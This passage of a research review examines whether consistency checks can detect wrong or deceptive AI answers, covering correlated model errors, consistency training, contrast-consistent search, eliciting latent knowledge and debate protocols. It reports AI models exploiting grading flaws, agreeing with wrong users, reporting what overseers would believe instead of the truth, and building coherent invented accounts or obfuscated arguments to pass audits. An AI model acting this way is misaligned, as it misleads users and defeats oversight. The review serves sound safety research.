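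A stable preference for one wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement. For four combinations of model and prompt from the GPT-4.1 family, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks. The difference between the two groups is hard to interpret because the people who ran the GPT-4.1 models wrote their own prompts, while the open-weight models all received the same one. Zhang and colleagues also don't establish where the preferences come from, so their results don't prove that shared training data is the cause.

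Whatever its origin, such a preference is a bias, and more samples make it worse for a majority vote. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time, independently on each attempt. A single answer is wrong with probability 0.6. The majority of three is wrong with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

and the majority of 101 with probability of about 0.98. The auditor would see a clear majority and have no sign that it was wrong.

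Changing the question can expose some of these preferences. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on 48 GPQA questions fell from 50% to 29%. The sample is too small to measure the effect precisely, but some of the agreement seems to have depended on an option's position in the list. Reordering the options can't expose an error about the subject itself.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

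Sending subquestions to different models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have given 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. An auditor who replaces weak models with strong ones may therefore get fewer errors, but the models may share more of those that remain.

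More recent tests show the same pattern in specialist subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult medical cases. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The researchers were looking for cases that defeat current systems, so this rate may not hold for ordinary medical questions.

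Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since one wrong option is often much more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both would give the same wrong answer by chance, based on the pair's error rates and on how often the other 36 models agreed on a wrong answer. They measured how far actual agreement exceeded this rate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose ordinary writing shared the most patterns, as measured by a file compressor, and 0.09 for the pairs that shared the fewest.

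This correction is useful for choosing a second model, but an auditor who wants to know how many errors go undetected because models agree needs the uncorrected rate. If all 38 models give the same wrong answer to a question, the correction treats much of that agreement as expected, even though no second model chosen from the 38 would reveal the error.

The same problem affects AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured which judges made errors on the same items when choosing the better of two answers. On the benchmark RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. By the formula for correlated noise used earlier for regional counts, six judges with this correlation reduce random variation only as much as

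$$\frac{6}{1 + 5 \times 0.42} \approx 1.9$$

independent judges would. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate on this benchmark, and the panel with the most independent errors didn't always have the most accurate majority.

Some shared errors come from a common convention rather than a false fact. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems where four models agreed on an answer that didn't match the answer key. Two of these were grading mistakes. In one of the remaining problems, all four models assumed that the energy of a chemical reaction should be given per mole, but the expected answer was per gram.

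### A false belief that affects both routes

An assumption shared by both answers can defeat the direct-versus-assembled check in the same way. If a model wrongly treats Franklin Roosevelt as President at the end of the war, it may name Eleanor Roosevelt as First Lady both when asked directly and when it works through the steps. The answers then match, but both are wrong. The check caught the error in the first example only because the model used the correct President for one answer and not for the other.

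Using several models doesn't help if they all make the same assumption. Suppose the company with four regions wants to know who manages the region with the most safety incidents. Its rules count every reported incident, but all the models it uses count only those that caused an injury:

| Region | All incidents (correct) | Incidents with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| North | 300 | 120 |
| South | 270 | 150 |
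| East | 230 | 90 |
| West | 200 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 430 |

A model asked directly who manages the region with the most incidents names the manager of the South. When the question is split into steps, a second model says that the South had the most incidents, and a third names its manager. The two answers match, but the correct answer is the manager of the North. Splitting the question further wouldn't reveal the error either, because the South would still come first if four more models counted the incidents in each region separately.

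The auditors' total would reveal the error, because the four counts add up to 430 instead of 1,000. If the company had no external total, someone could test the assumption by asking whether an incident without an injury counts and comparing the reply with the company's rules.

### What a correlation across models implies about one answer

The correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 in Bottman and colleagues' tests may seem to rule out many shared errors of this kind, but they don't. The agreement rate has two parts:

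$$\text{agreement} = \text{both answers right} + \text{both wrong in the same way}$$

Better models tend to have a larger first part, so agreement and accuracy rise together. The correlation can be high even if the second part is large, as long as that part is about the same size for every model.

Suppose a set of 400 questions shows a strong correlation, and someone adds 100 questions to which every model gives the same wrong answer by both routes. If $A$ is a model's original agreement rate and $a$ its original accuracy, the new figures are

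$$A' = 0.8A + 0.2, \qquad a' = 0.8a$$

A model with 70% agreement and 60% accuracy now has 76% agreement and 48% accuracy. The correlation is unchanged because the same two formulas apply to every model. Someone who looked only at the correlation would not learn that every model is now wrong on at least a fifth of the questions.

A strong correlation between agreement and accuracy helps to rank models and can help to estimate a new model's accuracy. Bottman and colleagues fitted a line through the agreement rates and accuracies of eleven models, then used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth. The predictions missed by 3 percentage points on average and by 13 at worst. But fitting the line required the correct answers for the first eleven, and the line may not hold for another set with more shared errors. Even if an auditor could predict perfectly that a model was 80% accurate, they would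 not know which fifth of its answers was wrong, or whether the errors leaned in one direction.

Averages over many questions have a similar limit. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested whether correct answers resemble a model's other answers more than incorrect ones do. They found support for this in question answering, text summarization and writing database queries, but caution that a difference across a whole dataset is a poor measure of how well similarity predicts correctness on individual questions, where people apply it.

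To estimate how many agreed answers are wrong, an auditor has to check some of them against ground truth. Checking only the conflicts would not reveal these errors. If 60 randomly chosen agreed answers are all correct, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agreed answers are wrong, because an error rate of 5% or more would produce such a sample less than one time in twenty.

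## Experiments and arguments on optimizing answers to pass the checks

Most of the models in these experiments were not specifically trained to pass consistency checks, so a pass or a failure was evidence of how they answered. But a developer who knows the checks can adjust a model's answers to satisfy them, or train the model to pass. The checks may then stop measuring quality, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

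### A forecaster that corrects its own answers

Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, the program writes the related questions that one check requires, such as the question's negation, and asks an ordinary language model to give a probability for each. It then calculates the consistent probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns only the one for the original question.

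The program can repeat this by correcting its already corrected forecasts. With a check on two questions, four rounds take up to 16 forecasts per answer. Because this is expensive, Paleka and colleagues used only the small model GPT-4o-mini and three checks (negation, paraphrase and total probability).

The corrected program can still fail even the check that the correction targets. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. When asked the first question, the program compares 0.5 with 0.6 and returns about 0.55. When asked the second, it compares 0.6 with 0.7 and returns about 0.65, so the two answers still differ by 0.1.

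In the experiments, the correction made forecasts more consistent on the targeted check, and further rounds increased the gain. It helped most with negation and least with total probability. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But the corrected forecasts weren't reliably more accurate, nor were they reliably more consistent on other checks.

### Why the guaranteed improvement can disappear

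This result is consistent with the theorem that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a better score. The theorem covers the total penalty for all the questions in a set, while ArbitrageForecaster returns the answer to only one of them.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and its opposite 0.3. The program moves these to about 0.82 and 0.18. The table shows the logarithmic penalties, which are the ones that the trader's profit reduces:

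| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions, before | 0.462 | 3.507 |
| Both questions, after | 0.395 | 3.440 |
| Original question, before | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Original question, after | 0.197 | 1.720 |

The total penalty falls by 0.067 whether or not the event happens. The penalty on the original question falls if the event doesn't happen but rises if it does. On average, the returned forecast is worse than the one it replaced if the event's true chance is 90%, but better if it is 70%. So the correction helps on the original question only if the model's answer to the added question contains useful information.

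That may often not be the case. People usually write the original questions carefully, but a program writes the added ones, and a negation that doesn't exactly match the original can introduce a new error. The guaranteed gain is also often too small to detect amid the random variation in real outcomes.

### Training on outcomes alone

Training can also make a model more consistent when consistency isn't the target. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions, which a program wrote from news articles published up to April 2025. Most of the answers were names of people or places. The model gave one answer and its probability, and the reward combined a point for a correct answer with a version of the Brier score. The researchers also added 2,000 yes-or-no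 questions from Metaculus. They scored every answer separately, so the reward never depended on whether two answers were consistent.

On 302 new questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Chandak and colleagues then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten checks on questions about events up to 2028. The table shows the average guaranteed profit before and after training, and the change in the second, "frequentist" measure:

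| Check | Profit before | Profit after | Change in profit | Change in frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| And–or | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
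| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| Total probability | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| All ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text gives larger overall improvements, of 44% and 19%, but the ten rows average to the smaller figures. The model became more accurate and somewhat more consistent overall, but its answers to a question and its negation became less consistent. An auditor who used only the negation check would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

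A reward based on true outcomes can still lead a model to give uninformative answers. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of cases, because a correct guess at low confidence earned very little reward. Adding a point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4%.

### Rewarding consistency directly

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding models for consistent reasoning as well as for outcomes, because outcomes take time to arrive and a model can be right about a yes-or-no question for bad reasons. Some encouraging evidence comes from a forecasting tournament for AI systems, where the winner had its model consider related possibilities before answering. For example, when the question was whether GDP would first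 shrink in the fall, it also asked about summer and winter. However, one tournament entry can't show how much of its success came from this step, and the paper doesn't report a training experiment of its own.

Andrews proposes using the largest guaranteed profit as a training penalty. This penalty is zero exactly when the answers are coherent, so a model can't bring it to zero by satisfying a few rules while breaking others. Andrews also warns that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour, since a model can follow the axioms perfectly and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

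Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the broadest case for training models to be consistent. They argue that ordinary training scores each answer separately and therefore can't detect some common faults. For example, if a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses, each answer may look reasonable. The fault appears only when someone compares the answers to the same question from users with different opinions. They propose training on

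$$\text{ordinary training score} + \lambda\,\mathrm{E}[\phi]$$

where $\phi$ is 0 if a group of related answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. Their argument is that people or models can often recognize an inconsistency more easily than they can write a good answer.

Pres and colleagues accept that a model could satisfy such a rule with useless answers, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore keep the ordinary training score. The weight given to consistency also matters. Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.20 and fails 30% of negation checks, while another always answers 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 and no failures. If the training penalty is the Brier score plus $\lambda$ times the failure rate, the second forecaster gets a lower penalty whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.17.

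Even a reward that avoids empty answers doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its description of its behaviour matches what it does. In one example, the model states a rule that implies it will refuse a request, and then complies. The training can fix this by making the model refuse or by relaxing the stated rule. Either change makes the model consistent, but if the request is dangerous, only refusing makes it safer.

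### Consistency training on models with known faults

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model already has a fault. They deliberately trained open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some of these had the model choose or revise its own answers and then trained it on the results. Others trained it to respond in the same way to two versions of a prompt, with and without a misleading cue. The table shows how often the fault became less frequent:

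| Fault | Runs | Share of runs where the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful examples | 160 | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in tests or grading | 175 | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 173 | 50% |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 174 | 25% |

The last fault usually got worse. To create it, Africa and Mani trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it, and the models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. A method that made the model's internal activity similar with and without the user's suggestion increased this fault by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Africa and Mani note that the method works differently on an ordinary model, whose answers without the suggestion are usually sound. In the models trained to have the fault, the answers the method copied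 often already contained it.

Consistency training may tend to remove erratic faults and strengthen stable ones. Agreeing with the user is a simple habit that applies to almost any prompt, whereas tricks for exploiting a test vary a lot. In one comparison, answers from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for test exploitation as for agreement with users.

But much of the improvement didn't come from consistency. Training a model on one of its own answers per prompt, without comparing or selecting answers, reduced test exploitation in 70% of runs. This training lowered agreement with users by only 0.7 percentage points, while training on answers that the model had revised itself raised it by 7.8 points. So having the model review its own answers seems to have made it more likely to agree with users.

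These faults were artificial, and the effect on agreement depended heavily on the starting model. Agreement rose by an average of 19.8 points in a base version of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions. The training also raised the average compliance score on a separate test of harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, where zero means no harmful help. Consistency checks alone wouldn't reveal this side effect.

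### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have also used consistency to look for truth inside a model. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that doesn't need correct answers. It takes a yes-or-no question and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The researcher records the model's internal activity for each version and subtracts the average for all "Yes" versions or all "No" versions, so that the final word itself gives little away. A simple classifier, or probe, then turns the remaining activity into two probabilities, $p^+$ for "Yes" being correct and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimize

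$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over many questions. The first term is the negation check. The second rules out the empty solution of answering 50% to everything, because it is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero.

The hope was that truth would be the main feature inside a model that behaves this way. On ten collections of language tasks, the method was more accurate than asking the models directly. But swapping "true" and "false" throughout doesn't change the formula, so even with a perfect score, someone has to decide which end of the scale means true.

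Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the problem goes much deeper. Take any feature $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. Let the probe give

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

Suppose each question comes with the opinion of a character named Alice. A probe that detects whether an answer agrees with Alice satisfies both conditions perfectly, even if Alice is usually wrong. Its two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term is zero, and one of them is always zero, so the second term is zero too. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible score.

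For 100 questions, there are $2^{100}$ ways to assign the answers, and the formula gives all of them the same perfect score. A real probe can't produce every one, because it can use only patterns in the model's activity. The consistency conditions don't favour truth over Alice's opinion, so which pattern the probe finds depends on how prominent each one is and on the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues also showed in experiments that when they added a character's opinion or irrelevant words to the prompts, the method could learn to detect those instead of the correct answer.

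### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to overcome this problem with a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a collection of statements as true or false and looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid \text{all the other labels}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

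where $y_i$ is the label of statement $i$, $P$ is the probability the model gives to that label after seeing the others as examples, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be correct.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing statements. One pair states that lying is more harmless than honesty, and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. Logic requires one true statement in each pair, but it would allow labels that favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other. The labels are easier to predict from each other if they favour honesty and correct code. Labels that favoured lying and cheating would also fit together, but the model assigns a lower probability to that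 meaning of "harmless". The method therefore depends on the model already having roughly the right concept.

To find good labels, the program starts with a few random ones, often eight. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a poor starting point.

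The results were strong. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after training on these labels, compared with contrast-consistent search and with training on labels from people or answer keys:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Wen and colleagues' labels | Labels from people or answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
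| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

In the last column, only the third task used labels from ordinary crowd workers. On the fourth task, five people were right about 60% of the time, so the method brought out an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels. Wen and colleagues also trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using labels from this method and one using human labels. The two versions scored about the same on average, though the first did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

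Wen and colleagues conclude that this success came mostly from mutual predictability, and that the logical consistency rules mainly prevented solutions in which every statement gets the same label. Removing the rules made the results only moderately worse on the questions about misconceptions. But the rules were essential when the model compared two replies, because without them the program almost always produced such a solution.

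They also built a task where the method was sure to fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. This failure is easy to accept because nobody could solve the task without more information. It would be more worrying if the method failed when the model has the knowledge to answer correctly but another concept fits the labels more easily.

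Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used a related method that takes less compute than Wen and colleagues' full method and repeatedly labels new statements from its earlier labels. They also tested contrast-consistent search and several other probes. When the prompts for mathematics problems included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation or changing the tense had much smaller effects.

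In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. All of them, except some combinations of many probes, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The prompt had asked for correctness, so a clear instruction wasn't enough to select the right concept. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to compare against.

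The methods were also too confident about questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions. A good method should give the opinions scores near the middle, but none of the methods that worked without correct answers for these tasks was much more confident about the mathematics than about the opinions. A consistent set of true-or-false labels can therefore make preferences look like facts.

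### Reporting what people would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder version of the problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the cameras will show, and people want to ask it what is really happening. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The people watching see nothing wrong, but the system's calculations may represent the theft.

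Training could produce two kinds of reporter, the part of the system that answers questions. One translates what the system represents internally and answers that the diamond is gone. The other predicts what a person would believe after watching the cameras and answers that it is still there. Both reporters give the same answers wherever people can judge them correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish between the two.

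Consistency checks may not help either. The second reporter says that no one entered the vault, that the stand is not empty and that the owner can collect the diamond tomorrow. These answers are consistent because they describe a possible world in which no theft took place. If the imagined person's beliefs form a single probability distribution, probabilistic answers are consistent too, because de Finetti's theorem guarantees that no Dutch book exists against any set of answers drawn from that distribution.

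The experiments with students and intelligence analysts showed that real people's beliefs aren't that consistent. A reporter that copied every human inconsistency would fail some checks, but training it to pass the checks wouldn't necessarily make it report the theft. It could predict what people would believe and then make those answers coherent, much as coherentization does for human forecasts. Its answers would become more consistent, but it would still report that the diamond was in the vault.

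### Whether more checks make a falsehood costlier

A common reply is that a false account becomes harder to maintain as the number of questions grows. Paleka and colleagues expect that an AI system would have difficulty passing many varied checks without a consistent model of the world. They suggest training a second AI system to write checks that the first is likely to fail, or choosing checks at random so that the first can't pass by preparing for only a few.

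This reply is right about falsehoods that a model improvises. If each check has an independent 20% chance of exposing a particular falsehood, the falsehood has about an 11% chance of surviving ten checks. Asking the questions in separate sessions makes improvising harder, because two copies of a model that can't communicate are unlikely to invent the same details.

But the checks aren't independent if all the false answers come from a single invented account of events. Suppose an answerer wants to report 350 incidents in the company's North region instead of 300. It could invent 50 incidents, each with a date, site, cause and injury status, and add them to the real ones. If it counts every answer from this combined list, the monthly counts add up to 350, as do the counts by site and by cause. Passing a thousand such checks would take no more invention than passing one, because the list already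 determines every answer.

Separate copies would need to share that list, which an auditor may be able to prevent. They wouldn't need to share anything if the falsehood followed from a rule each could apply alone, such as counting only incidents with an injury or reporting what a person would believe. Agreeing with the user is another such rule. Africa and Mani's models tended to follow it, and consistency training usually strengthened that habit.

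The existing experiments don't test the reply thoroughly. Paleka and colleagues optimized for at most two kinds of check at once, and Canavan and colleagues leave more demanding consistency conditions to future work. Someone could train a model on many checks and see whether its accuracy improves on questions with known answers. An improvement would show that the checks help correct that model's errors, but the model could still give consistent, false answers to questions people can't judge.

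A false account is harder to maintain when it is checked against facts that the answerer doesn't control. The 50 invented incidents pass every comparison among the answerer's own counts, but the auditors have 300 numbered case files for the North, and someone can try to match each reported incident to a file. To pass that check, the answerer would need 50 forged files, and perhaps also 50 witnesses or repair bills. If the auditors knew only the national total of 1,000, the answerer could still hide the invented incidents by leaving out 50 real ones elsewhere.

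## Oversight protocols: proofs and human trials of recursive decomposition

Checking the case files could expose invented incidents because the answerers had no control over the files. Debate and iterated amplification usually have no such record, only people's judgements of the subclaims. Those judgements are stronger evidence about the main claim when the subclaims constrain it more tightly.

### Ten subclaims and one conclusion

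Suppose a claim is true exactly when ten subclaims are all true, and an answerer gives each subclaim a probability of 0.95. The claim can't be more likely than any one subclaim, so its probability is at most 0.95. Each subclaim has a 0.05 chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of these chances. Therefore

$$1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.50 \;\le\; P(\text{all ten true}) \;\le\; 0.95$$

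Both ends of the range are possible. The probability that all ten subclaims hold is 0.95 if they rest on one doubtful assumption and fail together, and 0.50 if no two can fail at once. If the subclaims are independent, it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60.

An answerer who gives the whole claim a probability of 0.90 is therefore coherent, even if the subclaims are in fact independent and 0.60 would be right. The auditor can object only to answers above 0.95 or below 0.50, so the probabilities of the parts alone will seldom be enough to reject a confident answer. Splitting the claim further weakens the check. If each subclaim rests on ten smaller ones with probabilities of 0.99, the hundred smaller ones allow any probability from 0 to 0.99 for the whole claim.

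Questions about how the subclaims depend on each other can narrow the range. The auditor could ask, for each of the 45 pairs of subclaims, how likely it is that both are true. If the answer is always 0.9025, as independence implies, the probability of the whole must lie between 0.52 and 0.61, and an answer of 0.90 is incoherent. But an answerer who assumes that the subclaims tend to fail together will give higher probabilities for the pairs, and can still coherently give 0.90 for the whole.

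### Physics debates with human judges

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tested their rules for recursive debate on people before trying them on models. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). Two debaters who knew physics well argued for different answers. One was honest, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

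The first judges were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who tended to rush. Free-text debates were still unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. The team later recruited judges through Positly, another online service, and screened them. Judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would be about something the judges didn't already understand.

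Dishonest debaters first won by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or steering the discussion away from the weak part of their argument. Fixed rounds that narrowed the dispute to one claim helped, but the dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. Each fix worked against the trick it was aimed at, but the team eventually met a trick it could not stop.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

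In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds a long argument in which a few steps are wrong, but neither side knows which. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Under the rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't find a flaw in it.

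In their recipe for such arguments, someone defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, only the second assertion is false, and if A is false, only the first is. They then split each assertion in the same way, using a new statement. A true assertion splits into two true ones, and a false assertion splits into one true and one false, so after ten rounds exactly one of the 1,024 assertions is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

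An honest debater who has no idea where the flaw is will give each assertion a probability of about 99.9%. These probabilities are coherent whether the argument is certain to fail, because exactly one assertion is false, or almost certain to hold, because all the doubt comes from one shared assumption. The ten subclaims had the same ambiguity, but here the probability that the argument holds can be anywhere from 0 to 0.999.

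The debaters' rules addressed part of this. Giving A and B 50% each doesn't show that they can't both be true, so Barnes and Christiano had debaters state the probability of each claim given the earlier ones. The honest debater could then give A 50%, and B 0% if A is true. This makes the debater's position clear, but the judge still has to decide whether to believe it.

People could tell that an argument failed without finding the faulty step because they had another reason to reject its conclusion. A physicist may recognize the right answer from a general principle, or from having solved many similar problems, even when that experience doesn't help with the steps in the opponent's argument. The honest debater then has a direct answer that conflicts with the assembled one, which shows that there is an error but not where it is.

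In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, Bob could trace a false total to a single number because he could count the primes in each half. Barnes and Christiano give a contrasting example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a factoring challenge. A standard test shows that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Anyone who could reliably say which claim is false could factor the number, which is far harder than running the test.

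Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would fool a judge, since it looked so unlike an honest proof. They were more worried about the physics debates, where honest arguments also became long and fragile. These honest arguments had around 30 statements with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest disagreement about a statement at the bottom of the tree was between roughly 100% and 96%, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

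The debaters could have argued about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated, but the honest debater may suspect this because such approaches to physics problems usually turn out messy, which a layperson can't check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it would be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. They believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. But they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so better debaters might have found some.

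### The same difficulty in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification and debate both rely on a tree of questions, but amplification uses the whole tree while debate follows a single path. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained that this makes amplification harder to test on people. A tree with 30 questions needs 30 people who haven't seen the rest of the tree, whereas a debate needs two debaters and a judge.

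In amplification, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a question split into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. Barnes and Christiano point out that the resulting tree of subquestions can look the same as a good one unless someone unpacks all of it. This can happen without a dishonest debater. For example, a person who wants to know whether a large number is prime might ask one copy of the model about factors below X and another about factors above X. If both copies search, find nothing and answer "none", the person concludes that the number is prime.

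Comparing the assembled answer with a direct one could reveal the mistake, if the model can also run a primality test. But once amplification has trained the model to give the assembled answer directly, the direct answer is wrong too, so the mismatch disappears. To use this check, an auditor has to record the direct answers before each round of training.

There is also no opponent to look for weak steps, so ordinary errors can build up. If an answer needs ten correct subanswers, and each is independently right 95% of the time, the answer is right about 60% of the time. With a second level of decomposition, the answer depends on 100 such subanswers and is right only about 0.6% of the time. A decomposition that tolerates some wrong subanswers avoids this, and later work on debate made that tolerance a formal condition.

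### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary recursive debate, the person attacking an argument has to find its flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol that moves this burden to the side that built the argument. The prover, Alice, splits claims into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely each claim is. In the version of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the steps as follows:

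1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule for how their answers settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims.
5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities, put through the rule, gives an implied answer to the current claim. Alice wins or loses the difference between this answer and Bob's earlier probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.
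6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for it.
7. At the bottom, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Alice also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer to the main question. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers.

In the earlier example of a claim with ten subclaims, suppose Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0.90 and Alice says this is too high. If Bob then gives each subclaim 0.95 and treats them as independent, his figures imply 0.60 for the whole claim, and Alice wins 0.30 on average. If she had said "too low", she would have lost 0.30. Bob can avoid the loss by saying that the subclaims tend to fail together. But he states a probability for every combination of subclaims, so he has to commit to a single probability for the whole claim. The subclaim probabilities alone would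 allow any value between 0.50 and 0.95.

Bob's probabilities must therefore be consistent in two ways. Within a round, they come from a single probability distribution, so they are coherent by construction. Between rounds, his probability for a claim should match what his later probabilities for its subclaims imply. Alice gains from a mismatch only if she can predict its direction, so she is rewarded for finding bias in Bob's answers, while random noise earns her nothing on average.

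Bob can pass both checks while being consistently wrong. Suppose the claim is false because its fourth subclaim is false, and Alice knows this. If Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0.90, coherence requires him to give every subclaim at least 0.90. Alice picks the fourth, and a person judges it false at the bottom of the decomposition. Coherence prevents Bob from dropping the error as the claim is broken down, but human judgement is needed to show that it is an error.

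If neither side knows which of the ten subclaims is false, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives each subclaim a probability of 0.90 and the whole claim a probability of zero. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true. But if she says that 0.90 is too low, she wins 0.10 nine times out of ten and loses 0.90 the other time, so on average she gains nothing by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

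### What the theorems guarantee

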